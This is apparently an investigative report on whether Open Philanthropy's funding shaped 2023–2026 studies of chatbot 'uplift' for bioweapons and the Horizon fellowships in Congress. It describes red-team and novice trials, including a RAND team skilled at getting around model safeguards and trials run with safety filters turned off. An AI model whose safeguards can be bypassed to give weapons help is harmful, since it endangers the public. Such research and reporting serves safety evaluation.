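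Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger told Bordelon that data on catastrophes is "inherently limited because they haven't happened yet". He said that experts disagreed and that the arguments deserved to be weighed. This is a reasonable defence of studying rare disasters, but it doesn't explain the missing control group, because researchers can compare what people learn from a chatbot and from a search engine without waiting for a catastrophe.

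### The replies about future models

One of the hackathon study's authors, posting under the name "a g", answered the essay in detail, though not on behalf of the whole team. The author agreed that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons", which the author did not give. The author also acknowledged that the results did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the danger from non-experts.

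The team was considering whether to run the missing comparison with an internet-only group afterwards. Participants might by then have read the paper and picked up useful hints, which would help the internet-only group. A late control group could therefore understate how much the chatbot helped, but was unlikely to exaggerate it.

The author, a g, held to the main point, which was that future models would be more capable and make fewer mistakes, and that people would use them as cheap expert tutors, not just as search engines. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug development or general biology over the next three to ten years. Anyone who expected the models to help there, a g argued, should explain why weapons research would be different. The author also found the essay inconsistent, because 1a3orn had suggested that open models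 might speed up cures for cancer, which assumes large future improvements, but had judged the danger mostly by what models could do in 2023.

1a3orn answered that language models might speed up laboratory work as spreadsheets do, helping everyone by a similar amount, which would probably be good for the world overall. Most useful laboratory questions also sound innocent, so a private model with safeguards would answer them too. This reply weakens the case against open models in particular, but it gives less reason to think that the total danger would stay the same.

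Other readers thought the essayist had misread the GovAI paper. Seger and colleagues did not recommend a ban on existing open models. In a footnote, they wrote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. They defined "highly capable" models as those that perform a wide range of mental tasks about as well as a human or better, which excluded most or all of the models then available. On this reading, weak evidence about the chatbots of 2023 does little to weaken their argument.

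1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the GovAI paper was also unclear about it. Taken literally, the footnote makes the recommendation almost empty, since everyone agrees that developers should not release a model whose risks exceed its benefits. Elsewhere, Seger and colleagues wrote that it was "prudent to assume" that the next generation could pose extreme risks, and urged governments and developers to act in advance. The two passages can be reconciled, because taking precautions against a risk does not mean predicting it, but a busy official could easily read the paper as a warning about models only months away.

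The essayist had treated the GovAI paper as representative partly because, the essayist said, AI policy specialists had praised it. One reader pointed out that all four specialists cited had helped to write it. A co-author replied that none of their posts praised it as good and thoughtful, but accepted the essay's criticism of the biological literature cited and of how strongly the paper had made its case. Another reader called the passages on GPT-4 and Anthropic's tests somewhat misleading, but rejected the charge that the paper vastly misrepresented the evidence.

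1a3orn and a reader also disagreed about whether Gopal and colleagues, who ran the hackathon, wanted to ban open models. Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release a model's weights should be liable for any catastrophe the model helps to cause, whoever carries it out, and should have to insure against it. The premium would be low if insurers judged the model safe. The reader said that this was not a call to criminalise open models. 1a3orn thought it would amount to a ban in practice, because few people would have released free software in 1995 under such a rule. The proposal included "severe criminal penalties" for developers without insurance, so 1a3orn's talk of criminalisation had some basis.

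### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, offered another defence, arguing that biosecurity researchers often know things they think would be dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to obtain a virus. Outsiders see only part of what convinced the researchers, so they may underrate the case. The employee acknowledged that a researcher who has misunderstood a secret example is still wrong, and that secrecy makes the mistake harder for others to catch.

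1a3orn agreed that the problem was real, but argued that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and freedom from bias. 1a3orn said it should also explain what result would prove it wrong, and should invite trusted critics to work with it, for pay.

The SecureBio employee welcomed the suggestions but replied that democracies already pass security laws partly on secret information, for example about spying and nuclear weapons. The employee also set out the argument for liability. Language models without safeguards would soon pass 1a3orn's two tests, if they did not already. Safeguards could keep a finished model from giving dangerous help, but users could easily remove them once the weights were public. Making developers liable would encourage them to invent safeguards that last and to estimate the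 danger before release. Only the claim about the two tests depended on information hazardous to publish, so critics could examine the rest in the open.

Secrecy explains why Gopal and colleagues left the full chat logs out of the hackathon paper and offered more of them, case by case, to readers with a legitimate reason to ask. But secrecy does not explain why the study had no control group. The paper's main figure shows how many participants found each piece of key information, with the information itself blanked out. An internet-only group's results could have been presented in the same way without revealing anything more.

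### Whether the money caused the weak evidence

The tree establishes that several organisations in the debate shared a funder and that their published evidence on uplift was weak. The essay does not establish that the funder was to blame for this weakness, because it does not show that, without the funder's money, the same researchers would have designed better studies or policy writers would have cited the studies more carefully.

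Shared funding was to be expected in such a small field. By one informal estimate, funders linked to effective altruism supply 80 percent of the philanthropic money for work on the worst pandemics. If that is right, about four in five of the philanthropically funded papers cited would have such a funder even if writers chose their citations at random. The essayist also started from a paper by an Open Philanthropy grantee, which made finding other grantees more likely. A fairer test would compare how often funded and unfunded studies had a control group, across all the 2023 studies of chatbots and biology.

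The few comparisons available do not clearly show that the funder influenced the studies. Anthropic published no control data either, although its personal and financial ties to Open Philanthropy's circle make it an imperfect comparison. RAND, by then a large grantee, had already designed a study with internet-only teams, so Open Philanthropy's money evidently did not prevent a grantee from using a control group. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum post about the essay, mentioned that RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were writing up a comparison of this kind. Another commenter, james smith 4, noted that the funder had also paid for research that played down AI's contribution to biological risk.

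The reply from a g also counts against the essay's charitable explanation, at least for the hackathon, because the team had considered a control group and chosen to go without one. The reason may have been time, money or the difficulty of recruiting more people. It may also have been confidence in the answer, as Esvelt had been warning since at least 2022 of a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. In that case, the most likely effect of the funding was selection, meaning that Open Philanthropy supported someone who already held the view and who may have felt less need to test whether the danger existed.

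Some readers blamed habits within the AI safety community. One wrote that many people there had accepted the headline results because biology was outside their field, and admitted to doing some of this too. Such careless deference would produce the same citations with or without a common funder. A common funder can still make the problem worse if the people best placed to object depend on the same grants.

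### Revisions and later tests

Gopal and colleagues revised their paper on 1 November 2023, after the first criticisms. Another member of the team had acknowledged that they had not distinguished clearly enough between current and future models. The original abstract warned about releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models", while the revised one refers to "future, more capable foundation models". The revised study still had no internet-only group.

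The authors also added that the extra training on virology papers had not noticeably improved the altered model. Critics had complained that the researchers taught the model from public papers and then blamed it for knowing what was in them. 1a3orn objected that the revised paper contained no experiment to support the new statement, and argued that if it were true, developers could safely release models that had never learned virology, because later training would not restore the knowledge. One inexpensive attempt on one model is too little to establish that later training would fail. But Soice and colleagues had also proposed removing virology from the training data as one remedy, so the two sides disagreed less on this point than they seemed to.

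Researchers have continued to cite both experiments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites the classroom exercise, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) cites the hackathon. Readers cannot tell from a reference list whether later writers relied on a study or only mentioned it, which is also a reason for caution about 1a3orn's tree. Attention has since moved to studies with better comparisons, though these have also had problems. For example, Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND added a team of experienced chatbot users partway through its experiment.

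SecureBio and MIT's Media Lab later worked with the Center for AI Safety and a Brazilian university on a test that instead compared AI models with virologists. According to TIME, they consulted virologists to write very difficult questions about solving laboratory problems. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent.

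These scores support the prediction that models would become expert tutors. They are also relevant to the blocker test, because the questions covered practical problems as well as textbook facts. But the scores measured how well the models answered the questions, not what a novice could do with the answers. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety had both received Open Philanthropy grants, so the new evidence came from the same funding network as the old.

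## Whether findings differ by funder

Researchers test whether funding affects results by comparing studies with similar designs but different funders. If studies paid for by one kind of funder repeatedly reach the conclusions that funder would like, and differences in method don't explain the pattern, the funding is a likely cause. A single study can't show whether funding affected its result, because nobody knows what the same team would have found with a different funder.

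Medicine has enough studies to compare findings by funder. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a drug worked, 63 or 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

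Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on random assignment, follow-up and reporting of planned outcomes, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the treatment), so sloppy methods did not explain the gap. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The Cochrane reviewers inferred that there is an industry bias that the standard checks miss. For example, a company could run a well-conducted trial that compares its drug with a weak dose of a rival.

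The comparison with AI research is imperfect. A drug company has a clear interest in a trial's result because it sells the drug. A foundation that has spent heavily on preventing engineered pandemics may hope to learn that the danger is real, but it may also be glad to learn that it can spend the money elsewhere. Still, the drug trials suggest checking whether an AI study, even a careful one, asked a question that favoured its funder, and whether its conclusions went further than its data.

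There are far too few AI studies to repeat the statistical test. If half of independent studies reached a given conclusion, researchers would need about 200 studies in each funding group to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in drug trials. Only a handful of published experiments compare people who use chatbots for biological tasks with people who don't. These experiments are expensive, and the largest laboratory trial involved 153 people over eight weeks. Companies also run their own trials but publish only summaries. Results become outdated quickly too, because newer models are usually available by the time a study is published.

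### RAND's comparison with the internet

RAND's red-team study, in which experts played the attackers, is a good place to look for a funding effect because RAND was a large Open Philanthropy grantee and the study had an internet-only group, which the MIT classroom exercise and the hackathon lacked. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reported the final results in January 2024.

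The researchers formed 12 teams of three and gave each team one of four fictional roles, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. The suggested mix for a team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. For each role, one team had only the internet, another also had a chatbot labelled A, and the third had one labelled B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

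Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan received one score for its biology and another for its operations. Mouton and colleagues combined the two with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a plan with very weak biology or operations would score badly. For example, scores of 5 and 1 combine to 2.2, below their ordinary average of 3.

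The chatbot teams averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams' average of 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Teams with chatbot A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with chatbot B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). None of the plans reached the satisfactory range.

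Some reasons appear in the chat logs and interviews. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. Chatbot B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The study therefore provides little evidence about open models with their safeguards removed, which were the subject of the 2023 dispute.

With so few teams, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one point. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to confirm a difference of 0.22. Individual teams also affected the averages heavily. One internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario and received the lowest score of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the chatbot teams would have been nearly 0.6 points behind.

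The scores of three extra teams, all with chatbots, varied even more. Two teams with little experience of either biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. But its members had relied mainly on scientific papers, and their plan skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. No inexperienced team worked without a chatbot, so RAND did not measure how much chatbots help novices, who were the main concern of many earlier warnings.

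Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023. Their evidence did not fully support this, because a test with 12 teams could not rule out a gain of half a point. They added that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They also noted that one team's experience resembled Deborah Raji's complaint to Politico that people could find such material with Google. If donors had been pushing RAND towards alarm, one would expect any overstatement to exaggerate the risk rather than downplay it.

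It is not certain that Open Philanthropy paid for the study, because the funding statement credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and names no donor. Mouton and colleagues thanked Jason Matheny, who allocated Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts, for emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risks. The biosecurity gift of May 2023 came a few months before the exercise and may well have helped to pay for it, but RAND had other donors and its own income. RAND promises in the same document to disclose who funds its published research, but the phrase "RAND supporters" is of little use to a reader checking for a conflict of interest.

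OpenAI made a similar comparison at about the same time. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (January 2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom had GPT-4 and the internet and half only the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. Walsh discussed the two studies together. They are the closest the field has to a fair comparison between funders, since both tested planning on paper, used 2023 models and had internet-only groups. A company with a product to sell and an institute with philanthropic donors got broadly similar results, but two studies are far too few to rule out a funding effect.

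### The preview of October 2023

RAND had published an interim report three months earlier, on 16 October 2023. According to Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, which preserves part of RAND's web page, the researchers found that AI could generate concerning text but left the question of its practical effect to future research. They had not yet compared the chatbot teams' plans with those of the internet-only teams.

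The next day RAND announced the findings in a newsletter item, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). It described two troubling conversations, one of them about a cover story for acquiring a dangerous bacterium. The item ended with the accurate caveat that it "remains to be seen" whether chatbots posed a threat beyond what was already online.

Both conversations were the main news in October but a side issue in the final report in January. By then Mouton and colleagues had reviewed all the chat logs and classed these answers as "unfortunate" rather than harmful, because they generally matched information that anyone could find on the internet.

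Funding could affect framing and timing in this way even when the final result is null. The October version would have served a donor who wanted action on AI better than the January one. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two weeks after the interim report, so officials finishing the order could read the worrying examples but not the comparison. Cochrane's finding about mismatched conclusions is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since company-sponsored drug studies differed from others in how they interpreted their results as well as in the results.

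There are ordinary explanations too. RAND later described the October publication as a methodology report, and publishing a method early lets critics object before the results are in. Officials were also asking about AI that autumn, and a policy institute wants to be useful while decisions are open. No public document connects a donor to the date or the wording. RAND also gave the null result similar publicity, leading the same newsletter with it on 25 January 2024 (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024).

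RAND could have made the preview fairer, without delaying it, by printing what the internet-only teams had found on the same subjects next to the chatbots' answers. Readers could then have judged how much was new. An investigator could look for a donor's influence by checking whether RAND also publishes striking examples early in projects that depend on government contracts. If it does, the October report probably reflects RAND's habits more than its funding.

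### Sceptical findings from funded researchers

Some of Open Philanthropy's other grantees have also reached sceptical conclusions. Readers of 1a3orn's essay pointed to a paper on practical obstacles by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and to another in the University of Pittsburgh's archive for the philosophy of science, which they described as funded by Open Philanthropy. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at CSET, another of the funder's largest grantees, has publicly questioned whether knowledge is the main obstacle. Transformer's February 2026 overview, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, quotes Batalis as saying that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, and attacks remain extremely rare.

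RAND has published different conclusions. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users towards making biological weapons. They based this on examples of what newer models could do, whereas the 2024 study compared teams with and without chatbots. The models had improved and the method had changed, so the two publications don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that having the same large donor did not commit RAND to one answer.

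These cases refute only the strongest form of the charge, that Open Philanthropy's funding always leads to alarming findings. The funding could still make such findings more likely, even if many grantees publish sceptical work. In the drug trials, too, many company-sponsored studies went against the sponsor, and reviewers could see the bias only when they combined a large number of them. A more informative test would compare the share of Open Philanthropy's grantees who reached alarming conclusions with the share among other researchers who studied the same models.

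### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest test of practical skills, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The organisation recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were turned off. Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus.

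The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6 percent; p = 0.759). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion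 of complex procedures but did bring a modest benefit.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 40.4 percent of AI users and 18.8 percent of the control group to finish. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, guessed 27 percent and 12 percent, which was also much too high.

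Expert surveys often fill in for missing experiments. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. These estimates depend on how experts think test scores translate into practical ability, and they call for care because experts had expected AI to help much more in Active Site's study than it did.

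The trial's funding was much easier to trace than RAND's. Hong and colleagues named three funders: the Frontier Model Forum (which represents AI developers), Sentinel Bio (a pandemic-prevention grantmaker), and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Funders also advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the participants used, helped with design and operations.

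These arrangements created conflicts of interest, but the two funders on the board would probably have preferred different answers. A reassuring result suits companies that sell AI models, while a worrying one would strengthen the case for Sentinel Bio's work. The researchers also registered their main measure before participants began, and the staff who judged success did not know which group a sample came from. These precautions make it hard for a funder to change the result, but they can't prevent it from influencing the choice of tasks or models.

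### A digital test with a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, found a large effect. Researchers led by the nonprofit SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and over 17 percent with AI. The researchers described the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

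AI users also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the chatbots often scored higher alone than when novices used them. AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, where AI users averaged 0.534 and the control group averaged 0.582. All participants had received the key scientific paper for those tasks, and the researchers suggested that this had removed the need to search for information. If so, much of the benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding and combining knowledge, which would fit the weaker results in Active Site's laboratory.

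Only ten people in the study, all without a science background, took the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between AI and the internet from task to task. Another 47 people with technical training mostly did one coding task each. The acknowledgements list the SecureBio and Scale AI teams but no outside funder. SecureBio, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had helped create one of the tests, the virology exam. An organisation that designs a test because it fears a danger may choose questions that AI is good at, although the control group here answered the same questions.

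In November 2026, staff at SecureBio and RAND reexamined Active Site's data in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right components from a supplied list before starting the laboratory work. Active Site's records suggested that 56 AI users had chosen correctly and only 12 of them had completed the task, so practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested wrong components along with the correct ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made their last attempt with both the right components and the right method. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, compared with 21 percent among the 56.

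Rodriguez and colleagues argued that bad advice from the chatbots was partly to blame, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes. Critics of the funding network could see this as two Open Philanthropy grantees explaining away an inconvenient result, but Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave wrong answers in this task, and anyone with access to newer models can check whether they still do. It is less certain that better advice would have led to many more successes. People who chose the right components may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case 41 percent would be too high an estimate for the rest.

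### Results by funder

The table lists the main controlled studies, the virology exam, the forecast and the reanalysis. It leaves out the two 2023 experiments that had no internet-only group. The entries from before 2025 concern models that are now obsolete.

| Study | Funder | Comparison group | Result | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | Unnamed RAND donors and RAND's own income | Internet only | 0.22 points lower out of 9 (p = 0.64) | No measurable change in risk |
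| OpenAI's GPT-4 study, January 2024 | OpenAI | Internet only | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for experts, 0.25 for students; not significant | At most mild uplift |
| SecureBio's virology exam, April 2025 | SecureBio is an Open Philanthropy grantee | Expert virologists | o3 outscored 94 percent of them | AI can give expert-level help with laboratory problems |
| Anthropic's novice trials, 2025, summarised in *LLM Novice Uplift* | Anthropic | People without the model | Notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon | Contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 |
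| Forecast of Active Site's trial | None named by Hong and colleagues | Predicted internet-only group | 27 percent success with AI, 12 percent without | AI would more than double success |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Internet only | 5.2 percent success with AI, 6.6 percent without (p = 0.759) | No substantial increase, but a modest benefit |
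| *LLM Novice Uplift*, February 2026 | No outside funder named | Internet only | Accuracy rose from about 5 to over 17 percent | Substantial uplift on digital tasks |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, November 2026 | SecureBio and RAND staff; both are Open Philanthropy grantees | None; reanalysis of Active Site's AI users | Up to 41 percent success after correct choices | Newer models might help more |

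The results vary more with the type of task and the age of the models than with the funder. The tests of planning with 2023 models found little or no gain, the digital tests of 2025 models found large gains, and the laboratory trial found no significant difference on its main measure. Anthropic reported notable uplift despite having a commercial reason to find its model safe, and Sentinel Bio, which exists to prevent pandemics, helped pay for the most prominent null result.

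This is some evidence against a simple link between who pays and what researchers find. It can't rule out a moderate funding effect, because almost every entry differs from the others in its models, participants, tasks and funder. The same organisations also appear repeatedly. SecureBio had a part in the virology exam, the digital study and the reanalysis, and its staff advised Active Site. None of the money is known to have come from a funder that doubted the danger from the start, so there is no equivalent of the independent drug trials.

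A funder could also affect the overall picture without influencing any single study, by choosing which kind of study to support. A foundation that paid only for digital tests would probably collect many alarming results, while one that paid only for laboratory trials might collect reassuring ones. This choice matters more the further the usual tests are from an estimate of real-world danger, a gap that Turner (2026) examined in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. One useful check would be to repeat Active Site's trial with current models, the same tasks and more participants, paid for by a funder with no position on the danger.

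## Foundation-funded staff in Congress and federal agencies

A funder can influence policy without changing any research by paying the people who advise officials. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. One Horizon fellow worked on biosecurity for Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Another worked at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, and studied whether such controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. Critics say private donors should not pay government staff to work on subjects the donors care about. Horizon replies that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

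### How an outside organisation can pay government staff

It is normally a crime for executive branch officials to accept a salary from anyone but the government for their official work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 creates an exception, which Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explained to agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*. A university, research centre or eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, or four with an extension, and keep paying them.

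The agency, the employer and the employee sign a written agreement. According to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) guide *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency can pay all, some or none of the cost. Agencies have not had to send these agreements to OPM since 1997, so anyone who wants to know who is paying may have to ask each agency.

Under federal conflict-of-interest law, borrowed employees may not take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of their home institution, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. A Horizon fellow would therefore have to stay out of a decision to give Horizon a contract. The same fellow could apparently work on a biosecurity rule that Horizon's donors favoured, because the law does not cover policy preferences.

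The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does not appear to cover fellows on Capitol Hill, although Politico's Brendan Bordelon wrote that it does and Lazzaro (2023) repeated this in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) defines federal agencies to include executive agencies, courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress. OPM can add similar bodies, but the definition does not mention the offices of senators, representatives or congressional committees. Each chamber's ethics rules appear to govern fellowships in those offices instead.

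The Senate generally forbids private donors to pay for official work. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow, and the supervising senator judges whether a programme qualifies. Fellows funded primarily by one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. Elsewhere on the same page, the committee applies this restriction to fellows funded by any outside entity.

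The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) bars fellows from duties that would directly or indirectly benefit their sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one example, a drug company scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee on her company salary if she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company.

Disclosure is much weaker in the House than in the Senate. When a fellow arrives, every quarter after that, and when the fellow leaves, the supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, testimony to a House committee during the Covid-19 pandemic, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said the House kept no records of fellows. Even in the Senate, about 14 percent of 442 reports filed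 between April 2016 and July 2018 did not name the source of the fellow's pay.

A completed form can still omit the original donor. Stretton described a fellow who named the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as the source of pay, although the money came from an engineers' group. A Senate form that named only Horizon would likewise omit Open Philanthropy.

### Horizon's first fellows

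In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, an arrangement that lasted until they could launch their own legal entity and pay fellows directly. He said that even during that period Open Philanthropy had not played an active role in screening, training or placing fellows.

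By October 2023 more than a dozen fellows were working in government or at think tanks. The biosecurity fellow worked for Young, and Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds each had a fellow working on AI. These three senators were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's closest allies on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees that handle AI.

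Young's spokesperson said the biosecurity fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. The fellow mostly helped with Young's work on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. The fellow was therefore working close to decisions on a subject that Open Philanthropy had made a priority. Bordelon did not report what the fellow advised or wrote.

Open Philanthropy had said on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress. Bordelon also found a recruiting document, last updated in August 2022, that said the programme was open to people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. When Bordelon wrote, Horizon's fellowship page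 no longer included the sentence about shared interests.

Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks without believing that catastrophe is likely, so a sceptic could have applied. But people who already worried about these risks were more likely to feel that the fellowship was meant for them, so the text could have produced a selection effect without anyone rejecting a sceptic. The Horizon Institute for Public Service still recruits partly from the same circles, and an advertisement for its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* ran on effective altruism's main website.

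Horizon also recruits in public health. Brown University's Pandemic Center announced a workshop with Horizon to promote careers in biosecurity policy (*The Pandemic Center and the Horizon Institute for Public Service co-host workshop*, 2023). Recruiting at a school of public health should reach people with a wider range of views about which biological risks matter most.

### The ethics objections and the replies

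Stretton told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects from which their funders might gain. He described Horizon's fellows as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this "a conflict of interest." The description fits the fellow from OpenAI better than the biosecurity fellow, whose salary came from a charity that sells no products.

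David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

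Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, answered that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. Levine denied that Open Philanthropy or its grantees were motivated by money, and said many grantees working on AI policy did not share Open Philanthropy's concerns about catastrophe.

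Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his decisions independently but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Senator Rounds's office did not respond.

These replies are more persuasive about control than about disclosure. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux". Supervision is also limited when an office takes on a biosecurity specialist because no one else there knows the subject. The office can reject the fellow's advice but may struggle to check it.

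Whether Horizon's fellows complied with the Senate's rule depends partly on what counts as an interest. If only financial interests count, a fellow paid from Dustin Moskovitz's fortune could work on pandemic preparedness, because Moskovitz had no obvious way to profit from it. Work on AI rules would be harder to defend, since he had invested in Anthropic. If policy aims count too, as Stretton argued, a fellow from the first group should not have worked on biosecurity. Bordelon did not report that any ethics committee had found a Horizon fellow to have broken a rule.

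The first group probably met the rule's other condition, that the money come primarily from one individual, company or industry. It is hard to say whether later groups did, because donor-advised funds hide whether Moskovitz and Tuna gave more than the 39 percent that Grantable traced to Good Ventures.

Horizon's stated purpose is also hard to reconcile with the Senate's reason for letting outsiders pay fellows, which is that the fellows are there to learn. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) described Horizon as a pipeline of public servants who understand technology, for a government that struggles to keep up with it. Horizon trains its fellows, and they learn how government works, but offices want them mainly for what they already know. Stretton had told the House committee that fellowships were not meant to provide "free labor for congressional offices". Zwetsloot said that offices should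 ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

### Other sponsored fellowships

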